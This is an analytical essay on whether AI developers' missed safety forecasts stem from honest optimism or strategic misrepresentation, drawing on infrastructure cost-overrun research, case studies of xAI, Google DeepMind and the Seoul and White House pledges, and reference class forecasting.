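# Telling honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation in AI developers' safety forecasts

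## Two explanations for forecasts that are too hopeful

A safety forecast is an AI developer's public statement of when a safeguard, an evaluation or an alignment result will be ready, or of how well it will work. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) Governments, customers and investors plan around these forecasts, and some of the dates pass with nothing delivered. Suppose a company announces in January that outside experts will have tested a new safeguard by June, and in September the tests still have not started. An observer will want to know whether the company was mistaken in January or was misleading its audience.

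If the company made an honest error, it needs a better forecasting method, and outsiders can keep using its dates after adding some months to each. If it named an early date because it benefited from doing so, a better method will not help, and outsiders should expect more such dates until the incentive changes. The kind of statement the company made also matters. A forecast is what a developer expects to happen, a target is what it aims for, and a commitment binds it to act. A company can miss an ambitious target even if no one there believed or said anything false.

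Researchers have debated for decades why forecasts for bridges, railways and tunnels are too hopeful. These projects suit the question because promoters state an expected cost before the project is approved, and the accounts later show the actual cost. Two explanations dominate the literature. Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect better results, lower costs or earlier dates than the evidence supports. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately stating a forecast more favourable than one's own belief in order to gain something. Either can produce the same hopeful number, and the difference is what the forecaster believed when writing it.

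### Error or lie

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes the best-known argument that overly hopeful forecasts are lies. It compares the final construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion across 20 countries, with a baseline, the estimate that decision makers had when they chose to build. Final costs exceeded the baseline in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun was 28 percent, and averages by project type ranged from 20 percent for roads to 45 percent for rail. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

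Flyvbjerg and colleagues inferred lying from these figures by elimination. If poor data and simple mistakes caused the errors, they reasoned, costs should come out below the estimate about as often as above it, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. Neither happened. Optimism would explain why estimates tended to be too low, but the researchers did not find it credible that a whole profession of railway forecasters had failed to learn from experience for seven decades. That left deliberate underestimation, for which forecasters had a motive, since a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval. The researchers added that this was not final proof, because they had data on costs but none on intentions. Other scholars have since attacked both the sample and the inference, and Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) have defended them in *Five Things You Should Know about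 Cost Overrun*.

The 2002 argument bases its claims about intentions on the work of the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who had interviewed American transit planners, officials and consultants. Flyvbjerg (2005) retells one of the interviews in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. A young planner had estimated that a light-rail extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to redo her calculations to reach twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required. When she refused, he asked her superior to give the work to someone else. This evidence differs from a table of overruns because honest offices often go over budget but seldom issue such instructions. However, Wachs had only a small set of cases, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

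In 2003 Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Harvard Business Review* that optimism explains most overruns. Flyvbjerg objected in the same magazine that a forecast adjusted under pressure from above is deception, not a fallacy. Lovallo and Kahneman replied that experts do not reliably learn from their mistakes. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that he and Kahneman continued the discussion in private and agreed that both explanations hold. Optimism is present in most situations. As the stakes and the political pressure rise, deliberate distortion adds to it and may outweigh it. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise says that each explanation is strong where the other is weak.

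The change of position was already visible in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009), which two former opponents co-wrote. *Delusion and Deception* sorts the causes of bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. It argues that delusion and deception can act together, that errors are largest when they do, and that which of the two matters more depends on the forecaster's incentives and chances to learn. Managers usually blame bad luck. That is a weak explanation when hundreds of projects nearly all err in the same direction, but it is hard to rule out for a single missed date.

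### How an honest forecaster goes wrong

Delusion comes mainly from the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis and asked each to predict as accurately as possible the day they would submit. The students took about 55 days on average, some 22 more than they had predicted, and 70 percent missed their predicted date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

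Buehler and colleagues also asked students when their thesis would be ready if everything went as poorly as possible. Just over half missed that date too. The predictions were still informative, because students who forecast a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result. The students had nothing obvious to gain by giving an interviewer an early date, so delays on this scale can arise without deceit.

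Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), trace such optimism to the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own plan, rather than the outside view, in which they ask how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg repeats a story about this from Kahneman's own experience. A team in Israel was writing a new school curriculum and guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable groups had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had already known how the other groups fared when he made his own estimate, but he had not used that knowledge.

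The inside view also leads to anchoring, the habit of starting from the first number and adjusting too little. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Estate agents who had visited a house also valued it closer to a listing price that researchers had altered at random, though they said afterwards that the price had not influenced them. In a project, the first number is usually the plan, which normally describes a case in which things go well.

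Flyvbjerg objects that most of the experiments took place in simple settings with people who do not forecast for a living, so the results may not carry over to professionals. There is fairly good evidence that hopeful people believe their own forecasts. Simmons and Massey (2012) promised people either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a game, and even at $50 partisans were much more likely than neutrals to pick the partisans' favourite team. Working in a team, as developers do, may make forecasts more hopeful, because people who estimate times in a group tend to dwell on their own skill and their team-mates' ability, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. None of this evidence comes from testing experienced engineers with a budget and a reputation, so Flyvbjerg's objection still has some force.

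### Between honest error and deceit

Deception takes less psychology to explain. Economists treat it as a problem between a principal, the party that relies on a forecast, and an agent, the better-informed party that supplies it. An agent whose interests differ from the principal's can deliberately skew the forecast, and the principal, knowing less, will struggle to notice. In safety forecasting, the developer is the agent, and the principals are the regulators, customers and members of the public who have to trust its forecast.

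A missed date may have several causes other than honest error or deceit. One is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what is convenient. According to Kunda (1990), people reach the conclusion they want through ordinary thinking, but the wish influences which memories and rules of thumb they use. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, found evidence of this in an experiment. Their subjects took an intelligence test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before any persuading began, the researchers measured each subject's private confidence, using a payment scheme that rewards people for stating their true belief. The subjects who could earn money by persuading others were significantly more confident than the rest. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar result.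 They also found that people who expected to persuade others sought flattering information about themselves, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

These experiments weaken one step in the 2002 argument. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had written that optimism calculated on the basis of incentives is deliberate deception. That is true when someone does the calculating, but an incentive can also directly change what a forecaster believes, without any calculation. The forecaster then gains from the hopeful number and also believes it. Evidence that a developer profited from an early date is therefore not enough to show that it disbelieved the date.

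A forecaster may also have no belief either way. Flyvbjerg quotes the French architect Jean Nouvel, who said that the first budget for a public building in France is usually the sum that politicians could get accepted, and that in three cases out of four it "does not correspond to anything in technical terms". Flyvbjerg counts this as strategic misrepresentation, but strictly it need not be, because a person who never made an estimate has no private estimate to misstate. A safety date could come about in the same way if a press office chose the end of the year because it sounded right and nobody consulted the engineers. The audience would still be misled, mainly into thinking that somebody had worked the date out.

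Priorities can also change after an honest forecast. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, points out that planners deliberately alter projects during design, which is not necessarily bad. The Los Angeles Blue Line gained safer crossings and better pavements, at substantial cost, after its first estimate. Sceptics reply that promoters sometimes leave out foreseeable items, including safety, so that they can add them once the project can't be stopped. The distinction depends on whether the forecaster expected the change. A developer that forecasts a safeguard in January and moves the team to a product launch in March has said nothing false, unless it was already planning the move. This does not excuse leaving the old date uncorrected after March.

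The last possibility is a selection effect, a one-sided error that arises because someone chooses or publishes the most hopeful of several honest estimates. Imagine that five teams each estimate when a safeguard will be ready, that each estimate is as likely to be too early as too late, and that the errors are independent. If the company announces the earliest of the five, its date will be too early 31 times out of 32, although no team was biased and no team lied. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a general version of this for transport. Forecast errors can average zero across all the projects that governments consider and still be too hopeful, on average, among the ones they pick, because a lucky underestimate of cost helps a project to get picked. The stricter the competition, the larger the apparent bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau do not deny that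 deception happens; they think there is substantial evidence that it does. Their point is that a one-sided record cannot establish it. (An executive who consults five teams because one of them is sure to give a pleasing answer is, of course, back in the territory of misrepresentation.)

### When evidence separates the explanations

With this many candidates it helps to have a rule for what counts as evidence. A fact separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, here written for misrepresentation against honest error:

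likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the forecaster misrepresented) ÷ P(evidence, if the forecaster erred honestly)

A fact with a ratio of one is not evidence for either explanation, however striking it is. A ratio far above one favours misrepresentation, and a ratio close to zero favours honest error.

Lateness alone seldom moves the ratio far from one. The thesis students missed their dates 70 percent of the time with no apparent reason to mislead anybody. Even if dishonest forecasters missed theirs every time, a missed date would be only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, times as probable under dishonesty as under honest error. Honest developers may be more punctual than students, which would make a missed date stronger evidence of dishonesty, but someone would have to show that first.

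The Sydney Opera House illustrates the rule, because both camps use it. The first estimates were for 7 million Australian dollars and an opening in 1963; a scaled-down building opened in 1973 at a cost of 102 million. Buehler and colleagues use this overrun to introduce the planning fallacy, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues present the same overrun as a case of deception. Testimony from outside the accounts favours deception. Bob Carr, a later premier of New South Wales, said that Joe Cahill, the premier at the time, had ordered his people to get construction far enough along that no successor could stop it. That suggests deception, but a premier who believed in the budget might also have wanted to protect a favourite project from his opponents. The architect's son went further, saying that the published budget had been an eighth of the real one. He was defending his father, and his word is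 not conclusive. But if he was right, somebody had a truer figure at the time and withheld it, which we would hardly expect if the error were honest.

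## What AI developers have promised on safety, and how often they delivered

Before explaining why an AI developer missed a target date for safety work, a researcher has to show that the developer set a date and missed it. A bridge project's accounts usually show whether it met its planned completion date. AI developers make their safety statements in blog posts, interviews, policy documents and pledges to governments, and many of these statements lack a date or an agreed definition of when the work is done.

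### What makes a safety statement checkable

The verb usually shows whether a developer is making a forecast, setting a target or making a commitment. The head of an AI company made a forecast in 2023 by saying that models would largely stop inventing facts by 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set a target in 2024 when it wrote that it would "aim" to have a safety policy working by early 2025. At a summit in Seoul the same year, a group of companies committed to publishing such policies by February 2025.

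A developer that misses a forecast either believed something false or did not report what it believed. A missed target may involve neither, since a manager may set an early date only to make a team work faster. A developer that breaks a commitment has let its audience down whatever it believed, but it was dishonest when it made the commitment only if it never meant to keep it. Some wording falls between these categories, such as xAI's 2025 statement that it planned to release a document within three months. This states an intention, but most readers will also take it as a forecast, and journalists called the date a deadline.

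Any such statement needs four things to be checkable. The first is a specific date, since "early 2025" leaves more room for argument than "10 February 2025". The second is a baseline, the version of the statement against which people will measure the outcome. The third is a test of completion, so that the developer and a critic looking at the same facts would agree on whether the work was finished. The fourth is a stated confidence. A developer that gives each of ten dates a 70 percent chance should miss about three of them, and doing so would be a sign of good forecasting. Developers seem least willing to state their confidence, and none of the dated statements described below came with a probability.

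Researchers who study public works have argued for years about which baseline to use for cost overruns, because the choice can change the result severalfold. Suppose a government approves a tunnel on an estimate of 100 million, signs the contract at 130 million, and finally pays 143 million. The overrun is 43 percent measured from the decision to build, but only 10 percent measured from the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the decision to build. Some of their critics prefer the contract, arguing that early estimates are made before the design is settled. The contract is a fair baseline for judging the builder, who should not have to answer for changes made before it was signed. But the government chose to build the tunnel because it expected to pay 100 million. Anyone asking whether forecasts mislead people should therefore measure against the version those people relied on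 when they decided.

A figure for lateness means little unless its author states which promised date it is measured against. This is especially true in AI safety, where a developer can change a date with a blog post. If a company promises a safeguard by June, then in May moves the date to September and delivers in September, it is on time by the revised date but three months late by the original. A customer who signed up in March relied on the June date, but other audiences may rely on the revised one.

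### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company limits access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) to the staff who need it. The researchers looked for evidence in documents that each company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

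The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, and no company scored for helping citizens to understand the technology.

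The 53.3 percent figure reflects how much public evidence researchers found that companies kept their promises, not the share of promises they kept. The researchers gave a zero when they did not find sufficient public evidence, and on most points the companies had never promised to publish any. The problem is worst for weight security, since a company with excellent defences has a good reason not to describe them.

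The scoring was generous in other ways too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produced either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the pairs, which is respectable for material of this kind. The team settled the other 117 scores by discussion, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

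The scores are also weak evidence of how well companies can predict how long their safety work will take, because the commitments had no deadlines. The White House announced that the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately". A low score means only that a company had not demonstrated compliance by the end of 2024.

### The Seoul pledge

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

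METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The following summary combines the list with the links that METR (2025) had collected by March 2025, at most seven weeks after the deadline.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework out by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI |
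| Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Something short of a full framework | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

This record is better than the famous failures might suggest, but some companies had less to do than others. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. In May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. All three therefore had a framework before they promised to produce one. Many of the others waited until 2025, when companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks, according to the November 2025 update to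 the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

The share of companies that kept the pledge depends on the test used. Twelve of the 20 (60 percent) have published a framework, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having failed to honour the commitment. Crediting IBM and Samsung as well raises the figure to 70 percent. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, including Meta, which had published a framework. By that test, 37.5 percent kept the pledge. The Midas Project's highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

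Some of the missing frameworks may never be published. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full framework.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows the safety framework it has published. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes independent reviews, which Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission. Reviewers would still need definite commitments to check against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. It found the commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine later whether it had kept its word. Companies can also rewrite a framework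 after publishing it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### xAI's missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, marked the Seoul deadline with a draft. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, the company wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which would be by 10 May. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and it had placeholders where the important numbers should have been. For a test of practical virology knowledge, for example, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI wrote that it intended to set the actual thresholds in a future version.

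The date passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels, Wiggers (2025) reported three days later in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI published the finished policy, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on 20 August.

The slip ratio is the actual time taken divided by the forecast time, both counted from the day of the forecast. xAI forecast 89 days for its framework and took 191, which gives a slip ratio of 2.1 and a delay of 102 days past the forecast date of 10 May. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the framework six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline in February. Measured from the Seoul pledge, the delay is longer but the slip ratio falls to about 1.7, because xAI had given itself nine months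 rather than three. Both counts are correct. The governments at Seoul relied on the February date, while anyone who read the draft and decided to wait for the next version relied on the May date.

xAI also delivered less than readers of the draft might have expected. The draft had suggested example thresholds for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and in August xAI set a threshold for none of them. It introduced a different rule, that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also set a limit on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A model could qualify for release if it lied less than half the time, which was the example figure in the February draft. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay by a critic of the company, objects that half is far too high and that the test has almost nothing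 to do with catastrophic risk. A week after the framework came out, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code.

xAI had literally promised only "an updated version", and by that test it delivered in full, 102 days late. By the test of whether the blanks had been filled, most of the work was still outstanding. The company has revised the policy at least twice since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with a new California law, is dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. A further version (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

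### Google DeepMind's target

In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to have its initial Frontier Safety Framework "fully implemented by early 2025" (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the framework, the company would identify which capabilities could make a model dangerous, test its models often enough to notice when one was getting close, and apply a plan for reducing the danger when that happened. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company added that it expected early 2025 to fall well before the risks became real.

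The announcement did not define "fully implemented". It could mean that the tests existed, that staff had run them on every new model, or that the company had a plan for each danger. These milestones could easily be a year apart. Google DeepMind released a second version of the framework on 4 February 2025, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported, and a third that September. Google DeepMind (2025) has since added version 3.1, from April 2026. If the target had been a new document, the February version would have met it. But a company can replace a policy without having carried it out, and nobody needed to implement "this initial framework" once the second version had replaced it.

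As of late 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind met its target. It may well have done all the work in time. Google DeepMind avoided the headlines that xAI faced, partly because anyone could see whether xAI's document had appeared.

### Dated claims about results

Forecasts about research results are a harder test than promises to write policy documents. A company can usually finish a document if it assigns enough people, but a research result may depend on a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

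Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that they would be largely gone by 2025. If "by 2025" strictly means before that year began, his own later words show that the forecast failed. Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, looked forward in *Agents of action* to enormous progress on hallucinations in 2025 and called them "still a critical blocker" to wider use of AI.

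A more generous reading gives Suleyman until the end of 2025. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events with play money, at one point put the chance of a yes to *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at 8 percent. For the same question about the end of 2028, the figure was 40 percent. This is weak evidence, since the bettors were amateurs and "fixed" is a higher bar than "largely gone". A defender of the forecast could also point to falling error rates, and would be hard to prove wrong without an agreed measure. The forecast still belongs among the misses, because anyone who planned in 2023 to rely on unchecked answers from 2025 would have planned badly.

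In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* reported an optimistic forecast similar to Suleyman's from a former Google AI researcher. Suleyman was later more cautious about a related problem, saying it would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power before AI worked consistently, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*. A forecast in model generations is harder to check than one with a calendar date, because developers decide what counts as a new generation.

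Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also wrote there that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, much as doctors use an MRI scanner. The 2027 date is a target, while the 5 to 10 years are a forecast, which runs out between 2030 and 2035.

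Amodei's essay gives both a projection of 5 to 10 years and a 2027 target for Anthropic, and people who cite it can easily pick the wrong one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the projection, which is the right choice for policymakers who want to know what Amodei expected. Quoting 2027 as his prediction would misreport him. The two statements do not describe quite the same achievement, since a tool might catch most problems without working like a full scan. If Anthropic misses the 2027 target, that alone will not show that Amodei's forecast was wrong, let alone dishonest.

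The target has not yet fallen due, unless "by 2027" means before the year begins, which would make the deadline 31 December 2026. It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has met it, because nobody can tell whether a tool finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. Amodei describes an experiment that suggests a way around this. One team at Anthropic deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers could plant many different flaws and count how many the tools catch, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

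The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index raise a different doubt about interpretability, that "detection is not prevention". They may be right, but they are questioning the value of Anthropic's target, and their objection would still apply if Anthropic met the target in full.

### Dates still to fall due

The following dates are still open as of early December 2026. The nearest is 31 December 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by then.

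| Due | Who | What | Kind | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | Commitment | Yes, if each company names its auditor and describes the team |
| 31 January 2027 | The White House programme that those six companies joined | Minimum standards for internal controls | Deadline | Yes, if someone publishes the standards |
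| Every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic | A report on the risks of its models | Commitment | Yes, because the reports are public |
| 2027 | Anthropic | Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | Target | Not without an agreed test |
| 2030 to 2035 | Amodei | Interpretability that works as an "MRI for AI" | Forecast | Not without an agreed test |

The regular risk reports come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, where the company lists how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. They will be useful for studying forecasts because they have recurring deadlines, so outsiders can check several times whether the company keeps to its schedule. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge, which allowed four years to solve a central problem in alignment, also runs out in 2027.

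The auditor pledge should be unusually easy to check if companies disclose who their auditors are and what those auditors may inspect, because a company has either hired an auditor or not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced it had met its own deadline for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. If the six companies announce success in the same way in December, outsiders will have no means of checking their claims. A company could also technically meet the pledge by giving two existing employees a new job title.

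### Why there is no single "percentage kept"

Estimates so far of how often AI developers keep their safety promises are 53 percent for the White House commitments and from 37.5 to 70 percent for the Seoul pledge. Each estimate depends heavily on how the promises were collected and scored, so averaging the figures would not give a useful overall rate.

A collection of well-known cases will contain too many missed deadlines, because watchdogs look for failures and journalists rarely report that a company published a routine safety document on time. The Midas Project, for example, tracks violations of companies' safety policies, and it drew journalists' attention to xAI's missed date. This work is useful, and its focus on failures doesn't make the individual findings wrong. But the cases of xAI and Suleyman are well known partly because the dates passed unmet.

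Scoring silence as failure also makes developers look worse than they are, by an amount that varies with the subject. Companies have commercial reasons to publicise what their models can do, and all 16 in the White House study scored points for doing so. They have security reasons to say little about how they protect model weights, and most scored zero on that. Some of that gap must come from what companies choose to disclose, but the public documents can't show how much.

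Vague promises bias the record in the other direction. Google DeepMind's target can't be counted as a miss because nobody can show that the company missed it. The same is true of xAI's plan, in its August 2025 framework, to add further thresholds at some unspecified time. If critics rank companies by proven misses, a developer that gives exact dates and defines what it will deliver may look less reliable than its vaguer competitors.

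The mix of easy and hard promises matters most when judging a developer's next forecast. A developer that published ten promised documents on time but failed to solve the one research problem it said it would solve would have kept 91 percent of its promises. That figure is nearly useless for deciding whether to believe its next date for a research result, and the ten documents should not count at all for that purpose. Of the dated research claims described here, only the two forecasts about hallucinations have clearly fallen due, which is far too few to support a rate.

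## Correcting a forecast with the record of similar projects

Transport planners also lack a local record when a city builds its first metro, so they study other cities' metros. This method, reference class forecasting, corrects a forecast using the distribution of outcomes in similar finished projects. The planner estimates the delay from how late those projects usually finished, without trying to predict which problems will cause it.

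### The British uplifts

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out the method for Britain's Department for Transport. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new project. Ten projects is normally the minimum. The forecaster then ranks the projects by how far each overran its cost estimate. The funder decides what risk of going over budget to accept and reads off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. If the funder accepts a 20 percent risk, the uplift is the overrun that only 20 percent of the past projects exceeded.

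| Type of project | Uplift at a 50 percent risk of overrun | Uplift at a 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15 percent | 32 percent |
| Rail | 40 percent | 57 percent |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23 percent | 55 percent |

A motorway estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for a four-in-five chance. The road figures come from 172 projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). It recommends the lower uplift only to investors willing to take a high risk, or with so many projects that savings on one can pay for overruns on another. Someone relying on a single safeguard can't offset a bad result with better ones elsewhere, and should look at the higher figure.

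The first practical use came in October 2004, with a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism. Ove Arup, the engineering firm that reviewed the plan, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. It calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. The Department allowed a smaller uplift if a promoter had strong evidence that it controlled risks better than its predecessors, but Ove Arup thought the case for one here was weak. Flyvbjerg had warned that this last step, placing a particular project within the distribution, relies on intuition and can reintroduce optimism.

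The uplifts are estimates, and better data can change them. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355. The rail uplift at a 50 percent risk fell from 40 percent to 19, while the uplift at a 20 percent risk rose from 57 percent to 60. For roads, the uplift at a 50 percent risk hardly changed, but the uplift at a 20 percent risk rose from 32 percent to 47. Later British guidance, in *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, still tells planners to base the adjustment on an outside view of this kind.

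### From budgets to dates

In 2004 Flyvbjerg had too little data to produce uplifts for delays. Oxford Global Projects had enough by 2020. It reports delay as the slip ratio minus one, counted from the day a project won approval. The rule for dates is then

corrected duration = forecast duration × slip ratio at the chosen percentile

In an invented example, a developer forecasts that a safeguard will be ready in 12 months. In the reference class, the median slip ratio is 1.3 and the 80th percentile is 2.0. The corrected forecast is 15.6 months for an even chance of having the safeguard and 24 months for a four-in-five chance.

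The rule works only if the new forecast is the same kind of statement as the old ones. If a manager set the 12 months as a stretch target, multiplying by a ratio drawn from sincere forecasts will correct it too little. If the developer has already added slack to its public date, multiplying will correct it too much, because the slack is counted twice. Oxford Global Projects avoids this double counting in cost forecasts by first removing contingency from the estimates. Outsiders can rarely do the same with a date in a blog post, because they don't know how much slack it contains.

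How early the forecast was made also matters. The median overrun on rail costs was 19 percent at every stage of planning, but the 80th percentile was 121 percent for the earliest business case and 60 percent for the final one. The researchers had expected estimates to improve steadily as planning advanced. Their explanation is that a typical project changes little during planning, while a minority change drastically. Developers often announce safety goals before they have a detailed plan, which is a reason to pay more attention to the upper percentiles than to the median.

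### Borrowing from software projects

The table applies the real delays in the Oxford Global Projects data to a 12-month forecast.

| Reference class | Projects | Slip ratio, median and 80th percentile | Corrected duration in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 1.20 and 1.61 | 14.4 and 19.3 |
| Roads | 340 | 1.11 and 1.57 | 13.3 and 18.8 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 1.04 and 1.40 | 12.5 and 16.8 |
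| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 1.00 and 1.58 | 12.0 and 19.0 |
| IT, Britain only | 36 | 1.51 and 2.40 | 18.1 and 28.8 |

IT projects seem like the natural comparison for much AI safety work. The comparison assumes that the developer already knows how to build the system, which is a reasonable assumption for one that logs what a model does or restricts who can copy its weights.

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected records of 5,392 IT projects, 4,677 of which had both an estimate and a final cost. The median project cost exactly what its sponsor had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. On average, however, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few went far over. Some 495, about one in ten, cost more than double. The worst overrun was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

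Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Delays show the same pattern. For 962 of the projects Flyvbjerg and colleagues had dates, and among those that ran more than 8 percent late, their fitted curve implies that

P(slip ratio above x) = (x ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

By this formula, about 24 percent of the late projects took more than twice as long as forecast, and about 5 percent took more than four times as long. It also implies that delay is a sign of further delay. Half of the projects that have already taken twice their forecast duration will take more than 2.7 times the forecast.

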